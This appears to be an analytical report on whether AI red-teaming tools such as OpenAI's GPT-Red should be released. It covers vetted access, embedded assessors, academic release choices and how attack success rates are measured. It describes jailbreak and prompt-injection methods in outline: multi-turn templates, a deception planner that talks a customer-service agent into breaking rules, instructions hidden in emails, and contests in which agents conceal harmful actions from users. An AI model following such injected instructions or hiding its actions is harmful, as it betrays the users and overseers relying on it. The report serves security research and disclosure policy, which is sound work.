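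Outsiders also can't check how good GPT-Red is. They can partly test OpenAI's claims about GPT-5.6 by attacking it with their own tools, but they can't rerun the comparison between GPT-Red and human testers or see whether GPT-Red breaks other companies' models. Even evaluators with deep access to a model can lack the tool that tested it. For a June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, the finished model, a version without guardrails and the model's unedited reasoning. GPT-Red was not on the list of what OpenAI provided, though METR had little need for it because it was measuring performance on software tasks. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post.

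Knowledge of how to break AI agents may also become concentrated in one company. OpenAI expects each more robust model to help train a stronger attacker, which will help make the next model more robust. Developers outside that process could fall further behind with each round. OpenAI has also bought Promptfoo, which makes an open testing tool that many outsiders use. Human testers outside OpenAI can still contribute a lot, since GPT-Red is weak at attacks that take several messages and at injections hidden in images.

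The case for keeping GPT-Red's model file private looks fairly strong. But OpenAI could share some of the tool's benefits without releasing the file, so the case for keeping all of them to itself looks much weaker.

### Running the tool for others, or sharing its attacks

OpenAI could attack other companies' agents for them and report what it found, as it roughly did with Vendy. A small developer might gladly accept such an offer, but a rival would have to give OpenAI repeated access to its model and let a competitor learn its weak points. OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated in a more limited way in 2025 by testing each other's models, and Anthropic argued that no single team can explore every useful test, according to VentureBeat.

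A neutral go-between could help keep a tool's methods secret. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which an outside evaluator tests a Google model while "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". A similar arrangement might let GPT-Red attack a rival's model without revealing its methods. The rival would learn from a score how vulnerable its model was, but with no examples to train on, it would get little help in fixing it.

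Sharing a batch of attacks would help more with training. Wallace and colleagues sorted one set of GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. GPT-5.6 resisted most of the stronger attacks, so other developers might get much of GPT-Red's benefit from its attacks alone. But Wallace and colleagues warn that models can learn the patterns in a small collection and remain open to an attacker who adapts, so OpenAI would need to send new batches regularly. A leaked batch would give criminals working attacks on models not yet trained against them, though it would do less lasting damage than a leak of GPT-Red.

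Government testers are another possible set of users. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave the UK AI Security Institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, model versions without some guardrails, and the reasoning of its internal monitoring models. Separately, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had missed, and combined them with an injection in an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Lending government testers GPT-Red would go further than sharing sensitive material with them, because they could also use it on products from companies that had not agreed to the test. OpenAI would have to require them to get permission from the target's maker.

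### Vetted access to general models

Anthropic and OpenAI both run vetted-access programmes for security work, but these restrict general-purpose models that are very good at finding and exploiting flaws in ordinary software, not purpose-built testing tools such as GPT-Red. ThreatBook's closed edition of CyberStrikeAI, available only to verified enterprises, is a closer example of vetted access to a tool.

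Anthropic launched its programme on 7 April 2026 instead of releasing Claude Mythos Preview to everyone. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon and wanted defenders to use them first. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

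By June the first members had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then added about 150 organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements. The figure is good evidence that vetted users can find many serious flaws, though it doesn't measure how many the software's makers had fixed.

Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Successful applicants get Anthropic's most capable models with fewer automatic blocks on security work. Members of Project Glasswing move into the Specialized Access level.

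OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and added further levels of verification in April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI now calls this access Daybreak. Individuals must pass a government ID check and a "know your customer" check like those at banks, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a physical security key, which makes it harder for someone else to take over an approved account. Existing individual members who don't comply by 1 October go back to the ordinary level of access.

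Organisations go through a separate process. Reviewers may ask about their security skills, the defensive work they plan and the workspace they expect to use. OpenAI says approval is not automatic, and members must be willing to answer further questions after they get access. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says these measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

Members of both programmes use the models over the internet, so the company or its cloud partner can log requests, link them to a named customer and end access. This is a large advantage over a downloaded tool such as ARTEX. But a professional testing a client's network may send much the same requests as an intruder, so whoever reviews the logs still needs to know whether the network's owner agreed to the test.

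The checks also exclude some legitimate users. OpenAI considers how far an applicant can strengthen security more broadly, which probably favours large organisations. Under its contract, a customer must cover third parties' claims, without the usual limits on liability, if someone uses the customer's credentials in breach of the terms. A two-person testing firm might reasonably refuse to sign that. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Small firms are unlikely to lobby as successfully as large ones.

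Anthropic has tried to reach one such group, the volunteers who maintain open-source software. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* offers $35 million in credits to organisations that help them. The company is starting with a small number of larger grants, so many volunteers will probably have to wait.

A company with a general model can also release it widely and block only the dangerous requests. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5 in June, and its product manager Dianne Penn told Axios that the company might block some legitimate security work too. OpenAI can't do this with GPT-Red, because blocking its attacks would leave nothing worth releasing. But vetted access might be easier to run for GPT-Red than for Mythos Preview, since far fewer people have a good reason to use GPT-Red. OpenAI would have to check who the users are and confirm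 that each one owns the agent they plan to attack or has the owner's permission.

### Whether embedded assessors can examine withheld tools

In autumn 2026 AI companies began letting outside assessors work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the material to outsiders, who publish their conclusions. The same approach could work for an attacker model.

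Six METR employees now have equipment and workspace at Anthropic, which can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An early result is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on the pace of AI research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material. A report on GPT-Red under similar terms could say whether the assessors believed OpenAI's figures, but it probably couldn't show the attacks.

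OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists alignment, safeguards and monitoring as the subjects of the assessments. Safeguards could include defences against prompt injection, so an assessor might be able to ask for GPT-Red, but at least two of the projects have other aims. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviours such as deception.

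OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) finds the pilot much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the four assessors credible but agrees that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. An assessor with an employee's access could look for a tool that nobody had mentioned, rather than depending on what a fixed-scope agreement covers.

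A company can keep a tool secret and still let outsiders examine it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company let METR use its most capable internal models. A request for a company's most capable models could still leave out GPT-Red, which is a specialised attacker, so a future agreement should name such tools.

An assessor with access could rerun the contest against human testers and, with permission, try GPT-Red on other companies' models. They could also check who inside OpenAI can use it and how well the company protects it from theft, since withholding the tool stops working once somebody steals the file. Other developers still couldn't train against GPT-Red. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, says that repeatable tests and skilled evaluators matter alongside access. Only people OpenAI admits could repeat a test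 that uses GPT-Red.

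## What researchers publish and what they hold back

OpenAI withheld GPT-Red but published its training method and some of its attacks. Academic researchers also often publish some parts of their tools and withhold others. They have an extra reason to publish, because other scientists can't fully check a result without the material behind it. Sharing code is also now normal in security research. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) covers 2,268 papers from four leading security conferences between 2023 and 2025, and about six in ten came with code.

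*Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviews 54 papers on AI agents built to carry out attacks. Half of the papers released their code or prompts, and half withheld them. Those that withheld material were also less likely to help defenders in other ways. Even counting generic advice, only 26% of them included a protective measure, compared with 41% of those that released material.

### Four release decisions

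Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026) published almost everything in *AVISE*. Their framework tests AI systems for weaknesses and includes 25 templates for jailbreaks that unfold over several messages. The researchers ask users to report any flaws they find through coordinated disclosure.

Owiredu-Ashley's *ADVERSA* (2026) describes a system in which one AI model attacks another for up to ten rounds of conversation. Owiredu-Ashley published most of the system but withheld the exact prompts that worked. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, by Nakash, Kour and colleagues at IBM (2025), tested whether a dishonest customer could talk a customer-service agent into breaking company rules, for example by cancelling a non-refundable flight. The researchers promised to release their code and data, with attack details redacted, after coordinated disclosure. Heldt and colleagues, who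 compared how well AI agents attack and repair software, withheld the most because some of the flaws they used had no fix yet.

| Work | Public | Withheld | Who may ask | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lempinen and colleagues | Code, attack templates, test reports | Nothing mentioned | Nobody needs to | Without public tools, only malicious actors would have sophisticated ones |
| Owiredu-Ashley | Code, trained attacker model, scores, conversation logs | Exact attack prompts, two of the five attack goals | Researchers who want to repeat the work; "verified" safety researchers for summaries of the two goals | Exact wording could help attackers and would add little to research |
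| Nakash and colleagues | The paper, with code and data promised later | Details of how to carry out the attack | Trusted parties whom the attack may affect | Someone could use the attack on real systems |
| Heldt and colleagues | Anonymised results, analysis scripts | Target software, exploits, patches, full agent logs | Researchers, subject to disclosure and safeguards | The flaws are still unfixed, and future models could learn the answers |

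The IBM paper is not entirely consistent. Nakash and colleagues plan to redact the attack, but they also argue against "security through obscurity". Their main text refers readers to an appendix for prompt templates and details of every attack, and redacting code achieves little if the paper includes the same information.

### The MLCommons release rules

MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, has a more general set of rules. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreaks. They reject complete openness as the default and list five factors to consider before releasing anything. They don't define each factor, but their discussion of dual-use risks suggests these meanings:

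- Severity is how much damage the weakness could cause. Maple and colleagues consider the worst realistic harm instead of the typical one.
- Transferability is how well an attack developed against one model works on others.
- Scalability is how cheaply an attacker can repeat the attack against many targets.
- Patchability is how quickly and completely developers can fix the weakness.
- Downstream consequences are the later effects on people and products that depend on the affected models.

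Suppose one team wants to publish a scanner containing 200 jailbreaks that have been public for years, and another wants to publish an attacker model it trained, which succeeds against most current AI agents.

| Factor | Scanner using long-known attacks | Trained attacker that works on current models |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Low on well-maintained systems, serious where an old attack still reaches private data | High, since agents may have access to mail, files and payments |
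| Transferability | Low among models that developers have trained against these attacks | High |
| Scalability | High, because the scanner runs automatically | High, and the model also writes new attacks |
| Patchability | Good for hosted models, poor for old downloaded ones | Poor, because makers must retrain their models and the attacker can adapt |
| Downstream consequences | Small firms find old holes, but neglected products may face more attacks | Many products stay vulnerable until their owners or suppliers act |
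| Sensible decision | Publish all of it | Publish the method and overall results, keep the model file private and share attacks with affected makers |

Scalability is high in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. The rules also have no weights or cut-offs, and two careful people could disagree about a tool that falls between these extremes. Maple and colleagues separately ask whether a release merely documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it, and this is the most useful question for the scanner. A collection of old jailbreaks saves an attacker some searching but little else.

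MLCommons itself is much more secretive than this result suggests. Its benchmark uses only known jailbreaks, but Maple and colleagues withhold the list of those they chose, the rewritten prompts and the code. Publishing these would carry some misuse risk, since the researchers picked the settings that worked best for each attack. The better reason to withhold them is that a developer who knew the test could train a model to refuse those exact prompts and score higher without making the model much safer. A scanner that nobody uses to rank models doesn't have this problem, so it can be reasonable to publish an attack in a scanner but keep it secret in a benchmark.

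Maple and colleagues apply the same caution to their results, since nobody can take back a published result. They give each model an overall grade but don't show its results for each type of harm. For weapons of mass harm, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than an average across all the models. They expect to be more open about child sexual exploitation, because child-safety experts told them that results for individual models would help organisations that respond to it. They will publish such results only with margins of error, which they can't yet calculate properly.

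### When the public code can recreate the attacks

Some researchers publish the program that found their attacks but withhold the full set of attacks. *REPRO* (2026) describes a program that searches for jailbreak prompts and improves them. Its developers released the code, the starting prompts and the library of strategies, but not all the attacks they discovered. They acknowledge that users can generate their own attacks with the code.

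Withholding the attacks still gives a little protection. Someone who just wants a prompt to paste into a chatbot can't copy one, and has to install the program that generates them, pay for queries and risk losing their account. But this mostly deters people with little patience or technical skill. Anyone who runs the program gets attacks tuned to current models, and these attacks may be more useful than the withheld ones.

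Owiredu-Ashley's release has the same weakness, because its list of released items includes the attacker model that wrote the secret prompts. The model succeeded in 4 of 15 conversations, three times in the first round. It probably wouldn't write the same prompts again, but someone who ran it often enough would presumably get others that work. The model is arguably more useful to an attacker than the prompts, because ordinary models often refuse to write attacks. GPT-4 refused about 85% of such requests in early trials. Still, withholding the model might only have delayed a capable attacker, since training it took about ten hours on one high-end processor.

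If the AVISE team had published its program and withheld its templates, it would have kept back the less valuable part, which came from an earlier paper anyway. Lempinen and colleagues tried the 25 templates on nine models, first with a small language model adapting each message after the opening one to the target's last reply, and then unchanged. They read the conversations and found that the fixed templates had produced harmful instructions in 19 of 225 attempts and the adapted ones in 108. The fixed templates failed largely because the targets' replies departed from the script. Each template had only one run per model in each condition, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap is large.

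Nakash and colleagues also measured how much the components of their system contribute. The full system got an agent running on GPT-4o to break the airline's rules in 70% of attempts. Without the component that plans the deception, the rate fell to about 47%, little better than the 43% for a simulated customer with no strategy. So the planner is the most important part to redact. But it is an ordinary language model with special instructions, and the paper explains what it does, so a skilled reader could probably write a substitute.

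Heldt and colleagues' split between public and withheld material protects much more. Their public tables and scripts contain no target software or exploits, and running the scripts cannot produce either. A builder considering partial release should try to recreate the withheld part from the public part and see how long it takes.

### Rebuilding a tool from its paper

Sometimes a paper alone gives enough detail to reproduce an attack. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents turn 30 published jailbreak methods into working programs. One agent planned each program, a second wrote it and a third checked it against the plan. This took an average of 28 minutes per attack. Eight of the attacks had no usable public code, so the agents worked only from the papers' text. On average, their versions of those eight had success rates between 4 and 5 percentage points below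 the published ones.

Access to the original code can still make a big difference. Fang and colleagues used agents to rebuild five attacks with and without it, and the average success rate was 86.3% with the code and 66.5% without. The gap was about 5 points for the simplest attacks and 49 for the most affected one. Withholding code therefore seems to protect substantially against some complicated attacks but very little against simple ones. However, the agents copied prompt templates word for word from the papers, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could rebuild withheld prompts.

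Legitimate researchers can also use such agents to replace missing code, but an agent can't recover the records of someone else's experiment. *Zero-Interaction Security* (2019) describes an attempt to reproduce five security schemes, none of which had public code or data. On request, one scheme's team sent its code and another's sent its data. The researchers rebuilt all five schemes from the papers, but couldn't replicate the original results without the original data.

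### Asking for withheld material

Researchers who offer material on request say little about who qualifies. Owiredu-Ashley doesn't explain how a safety researcher becomes "verified", and Nakash and colleagues don't explain what makes a party trusted. In both cases the researchers who hold the material seem to decide. They might approve a criminal with a convincing university email address and refuse a genuine critic. Anyone who doubts a result has to request the evidence from the researchers who published it, who would be embarrassed if it were wrong.

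The REPRO developers' rule is easier to apply. They will share the attacks on request with any company whose model they tested, so they only need to confirm that a request comes from one of a few known companies. They don't offer them to independent researchers or to small firms that build products on those models.

MLCommons lets only authorised auditors and trusted researchers see its evidence, under controlled conditions. The only outside access Maple and colleagues describe so far is a review of the attack code by an unnamed member organisation. People from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA helped write the benchmark paper, and Google made two of the eight models, so a review by an unconnected auditor would be more convincing.

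Release statements can't show how often people receive what they ask for, because researchers usually write them before any requests arrive. Figures from other sciences are discouraging. For *Data sharing statements*, researchers emailed 419 clinical study authors who had promised to share data on request. Of these, 137 answered, of whom 43 were able or willing to share and 49 set conditions. *A quantitative account of how limited information sharing undermines comprehensive literature syntheses* reports that 52% of requests made for a series of neuroimaging reviews got a reply and 29% produced something useful. *Estimating social bias in data sharing behaviours* reports a similar response rate of 54%, and cites an earlier study in which authors ignored 86% of requests.

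Sharing attack material on request is probably worth much less to other researchers than publishing it, unless someone commits to answering requests within a fixed time. Jailbreak prompts don't raise the privacy problems that medical data does, but people who study attacks have more reason than medical researchers to be wary of strangers.

Even a company that needs the material may not respond. In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers describe holding back their findings to give AI companies time to respond. They wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address in April and May 2026 and received no meaningful feedback. They then emailed individual safety researchers at the company, and one answered. OpenAI's support staff thanked them and passed the report on.

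### What summary results let a reader check

Readers who have only summary results can still check the arithmetic and look for inconsistencies. Anyone can use the public outcomes and scripts to recompute the tables in the study by Heldt and colleagues. That would expose a calculation error but not a faulty grading program, because readers can't see the target software or run the agents again. Heldt and colleagues acknowledge that this limits independent replication.

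The MLCommons benchmark sends 24 plain requests for each type of harm to eight models, or 192 per type. The reported rate of 1.56% unsafe answers for violent crime therefore represents only three answers.

The automated judge's reported accuracy is harder to reconcile with the main results. On answers that people had also labelled, the judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones and correctly flagged 83.6% of the unsafe ones. A judge with those rates should flag at least 37.9% of any large set of answers, even if all of them are safe. In the main test, it flagged only 11.08% of answers to plain requests and 18.65% of answers to jailbreaks. It must have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of safe answers there, perhaps because the labelled answers were harder to judge. Maple and colleagues warn that the error may vary between models and attacks. A reader would need the answers to check the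 main results' accuracy.

Publishing the code doesn't guarantee that a result will hold up either. Olszewski and colleagues spent more than eight person-years checking nearly 750 papers on machine learning and security from 2013 to 2022. Only about 18% of the papers had available, working code, according to *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026). *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) adds that only 20% of the code repositories they tested gave the published results. Some conferences award badges to papers with working code, but for the basic badges, volunteers check only that the code can produce results, not that it produced the numbers in the paper.

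Withholding code may reduce reproducibility less than it seems to, since much of the public code doesn't work. But outsiders can at least discover that public code fails. For withheld material, Maple and colleagues suggest secure evidence stores, timestamped submissions and checks by third parties. A research group could also publish a digital fingerprint of each withheld file with its paper, but an auditor would still have to examine the files to judge whether the results were right.

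## Collaboration, comparable results and standards

When researchers withhold their attacks, nobody outside the group can repeat the test. A public tool avoids this problem, and if enough people adopt it, it can become a shared standard. Outsiders clearly add tests to some public tools, but there is much less evidence that buyers name particular tools in contracts. Two testers can also run the same version of a tool, though that is often not enough to make their results comparable.

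### Who builds on public tools

AgentDojo, developed by researchers at ETH Zurich, is probably the best example of outside contribution, since the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute have both built on it. Anyone can also propose additions to Inspect's collection of ready-made evaluations, which the UK institute maintains with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute.

It is harder to say how much outsiders have added to garak and PyRIT. GitHub stars don't measure this, since people can star a project without ever running it. On 9 November 2026, garak had about 10,000 stars, PyRIT 4,800 and Inspect 3,200, according to Agent Security Index. Promptfoo had 27,000, more than the other three combined, but that doesn't mean it receives more tests from outsiders.

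Publishing a tool also lets outsiders examine its limits. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* looks at whether PyRIT can support a complete test of an AI agent, from preparing attacks to reporting on them. According to the paper, Microsoft designed PyRIT to test behaviour that passes through a model, not to control real autonomous systems. A buyer who asked for "a PyRIT test" of an agent might therefore get a less complete test than they expected.

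There is little public evidence that buyers write such requests into contracts. The *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used guidance on software security, includes a broader guide to judging companies that sell red teaming and the tools they use. Using such a guide seems more practical than naming a tool in a contract, because the specified version would soon be out of date. Inspect, for example, had reached release 0.3.288 by November.

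### What the OWASP manual standardises

OWASP (2025) published a first guide to red teaming generative AI in January of that year. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) followed on 20 October 2026 and divides a test into eight phases. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described them when the draft was open for comment in July:

1. Planning: agree on the goals, the team and the rules of engagement.
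2. Reconnaissance: learn about the target, for example by inferring which model it uses from the way it refuses requests.
3. Mapping: chart every point where someone can reach or influence the system.
4. Exploitation: carry out the attacks.
5. Persistence: check whether an attack can outlast one chat session, for example by corrupting an agent's memory.
6. Impact: work out what data the attack exposed and how far the damage could spread.
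7. Reporting: score the results in a way that others can reproduce.
8. Remediation: pair each successful attack with a way of detecting it, and add the attack to the tests that run on later versions.

The manual is guidance that OWASP cannot enforce, though it could become binding if a buyer or regulator adopted it. Neither OWASP's summary nor NeuralTrust's account mentions a tool that testers must use, so the manual seems to standardise the order of work and the terms for reporting it. Resilient Cyber's *Implementing GenAI Red Teaming* reports that the 2025 guide recommends tools in general terms because they make testing faster and more consistent. The contents page of OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a separate guide to AI security, includes a section listing open-source red-teaming tools. The list helps testers find tools but doesn't establish that they give equivalent results.

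Standards can also make attack methods public. The manual's appendix features Echo Chamber, a jailbreak technique that NeuralTrust developed, so it also gives the company some publicity.

### NIST, ISO and ETSI on disclosing test methods

Official standards cover how to organise a test in more detail than what to publish about it. NIST AI 600-1, as quoted in Promptfoo's *OWASP red teaming*, links the quality of red-teaming results to the team's background and expertise. This is a good reason to report who did the testing, but it does not oblige anyone to publish their attacks.

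ISO/IEC 29147, an international standard on vulnerability disclosure, covers how makers receive reports of flaws and inform users. It therefore applies to what a testing tool finds, not to the tool itself. The newer ISO/IEC 27090 covers security threats to AI systems. OWASP says its AI Exchange shaped that standard and the draft security standard for the EU AI Act, which is one way for openly written guidance to reach official texts. Under the baseline AI security requirements from ETSI, a European standards body, developers should share test findings with the organisations that operate the system, but the public may never see them.

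A tester could probably follow all of this and still keep every prompt secret. OpenAI's own practice also leaves a lot of discretion. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, list details a developer might choose to disclose, including the versions tested, the kinds of testing, the testers' backgrounds and selected examples. The list omits the number of attempts, which readers need to interpret a success rate.

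Shared categories are more developed than shared measurements. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) matches 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks, including those of NIST and ISO. Two testers can use it to classify their findings the same way, but their success rates may still come from very different tests.

### How 5% and 40% can describe the same model

Two testers can report attack success rates of 5% and 40% for the same model solely because they made different numbers of attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that ten in a row fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%.

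| Attempts allowed per goal | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. If 5 goals out of 100 succeed every time and the other 95 never do, the success rate is 5% after one attempt and after ten. With the same average of 5% per attempt, the rate after ten is 50% if no goal succeeds more than once. So a reader can't reliably convert one tester's figure into the other's without the detailed results. Conversion is even harder when an attacker learns from each failure, because the chance of success changes between attempts.

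The manual's suggested measures include pass@k, which here means the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. This makes the number of attempts explicit, but two testers still have to choose the same k to compare results.

The choice of attacks and the definition of success matter just as much. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analyse a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models with instructions hidden in emails, web pages and code. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply hid this from the user. The results for two of the models look very different depending on what one counts:

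| What the figure counts | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts, as a share of all attempts | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Attempts in which the agent took the harmful action, hidden or not | 1% to 3% | About 16% |
| Selected attacks that worked when the researchers reran them | 2.5% | 45% |
| Scenarios that somebody broke at least once | 35% | 100% |

The 2,679 selected attacks had each already worked on at least one model, so they succeeded more often than the average attempt. Claude Opus 4.5 did better than Gemini on every measure, but someone who read an attack success rate of 35% for Claude in one report and 8.5% for Gemini in another would conclude the opposite.

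Changing the attacks can also change how models rank. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest model to break when Dziemian and colleagues counted all attempts. On the selected attacks, Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%) did worse than Gemini.

The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Contestants could try an attack, see the agent's response and then decide whether to submit it for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

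In this contest, a program checked the agent's actions and an AI model scored its final reply from 0 to 10. The reply had to score above 7 on each criterion, a threshold that the organisers based on earlier contests and did not tune for this one. Other contests use human judges. GSMA's *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* lets the organiser, a mobile industry association, replace judges and change the judging criteria at any time without notice, which would make it hard to compare entries within the same contest. CSET found no tool with a built-in process for human scoring, so testers who want people to check an AI judge's scores usually have to arrange it themselves.

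Running the same version of a tool removes some of these differences. Two testers who use the same set of garak probes and the same detectors at least send the same prompts and score the replies in the same way. With PyRIT, they also need the same attacker model. With either tool, they need the same version of the target with the same settings. For example, letting the Kimi K2 model reason before it answered reduced the success rate of the selected attacks from 35% to 30%.

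Some variation remains even then. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks on the models they had originally broken, many failed. Even on the Claude and GPT models, which were among the more consistent, reruns succeeded only 50% of the time or somewhat more. Small samples add uncertainty. Five successes in 100 attempts are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%, though that would not explain a gap between 5% and 40%.

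Instead of measuring success rates, a tester could estimate what an attack costs. FAR.AI, a research organisation, did this for four models under identical conditions. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. A cost is easier to compare with a real attacker's budget than a percentage is, but the estimate still depends on the testers' skill and which attacks they knew.

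### Why a good score on a public test can mislead

Results from public tests are easier to compare and check, but developers can train a model to pass those tests. They may do so deliberately, or the tests may end up in the training text they collect from the web. The model's score then improves more than its security does.

Two contests backed by Microsoft show how a sensible defence can make published attacks less useful for testing. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a contest in which 839 people attacked an email assistant, and its organisers released the code and all 208,095 unique attacks. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge* (2025) explains that, for the next contest, the organisers added a blocklist based on the earlier submissions. Blocking known attacks is sensible because some attackers will copy them. But anyone who then tested the assistant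 with the published attacks would mostly be testing the blocklist.

GPT-5.6 did far worse against attacks that OpenAI had left out of its training. Dziemian and colleagues also cite defences that blocked every attack in their original tests and then failed against attackers who adapted to them.

Public attacks remain useful for checking that a fixed vulnerability hasn't returned, as in the manual's remediation phase. They provide much weaker evidence of how well a system would resist attacks that nobody has published yet.

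Results from private tests are hard to verify. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results for 78 model releases but keeps the test items private "so they stay out of training data". Outsiders can't check for badly written items or mistakes by the judge. They have to trust Gray Swan, which also sells testing to some of the companies it ranks. Secrecy is also hard to maintain, because testing a hosted model means sending the prompts to its developer's servers. The developer could store them and train on them, unless an agreement prevents it.

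### Combining a public method with secret attacks

A tester can publish the method and keep the attacks secret, as MLCommons partly does. Readers can then check whether the scenarios are realistic and the judge is sound, though not whether the reported score is right.

The tester could also split the attacks at random into a public half and a secret half. Suppose both halves succeed 40% of the time against a model. After retraining, the public half succeeds 1% of the time and the secret half 30%. The model has improved by about 10 percentage points against attacks of this kind, and most of the 39-point gain on the public half came from learning those particular attacks.

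Gray Swan released its contest software, including the scenarios, but only 95 of the successful attacks. It chose attacks that worked against the open-weight model Qwen and failed against every closed model tested, so they are a poor sample for measuring closed models. A company that ran only these attacks against one of those closed models should expect an attack success rate close to 0%.

The withheld attacks are more dangerous and more informative than the published ones. The 44 selected attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, so publishing them would have given criminals working attacks on many products at once. Gray Swan offers to run the full set against a model on request, so outsiders can get a comparable score without seeing the attacks.

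Even secret tests need replacing, and Dziemian and colleagues aim to run a new contest every quarter with new scenarios. This keeps the test fresh but makes it hard to tell whether models are improving or the new scenarios are just easier. Reusing some old attacks helps, though it can introduce a bias. Attacks selected from the contest later succeeded 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, which had not taken part, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of that difference probably reflects better security. But some of the attacks had been selected because they worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none had been selected for working on Gemini 3 Pro. A fairer comparison would leave out every attack selected because it worked on either model.

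### The Gray Swan Arena

Gray Swan runs its contests on a platform called the Arena, where people compete for prizes by getting AI models to break their rules. It relaunched the platform on 20 October 2026 with a contest on indirect prompt injection and $300,000 in prizes. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) lists Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI as the sponsors. New scenarios came out each week until 2 November.

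Gray Swan's public Arena uses models with their safeguards on, in simulated environments. The company also runs private arenas for AI companies, sometimes using models without safeguards. These admit only vetted people who have signed nondisclosure agreements. Gray Swan (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would help its UK counterpart judge a contest in attacking AI agents.

A contest supplies new attacks from motivated people, which a fixed library can't do. In a later contest, from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to Gray Swan. These rates are not directly comparable with those from the earlier contest, because the November figures count each user message as an attempt, whereas the earlier ones count chats.

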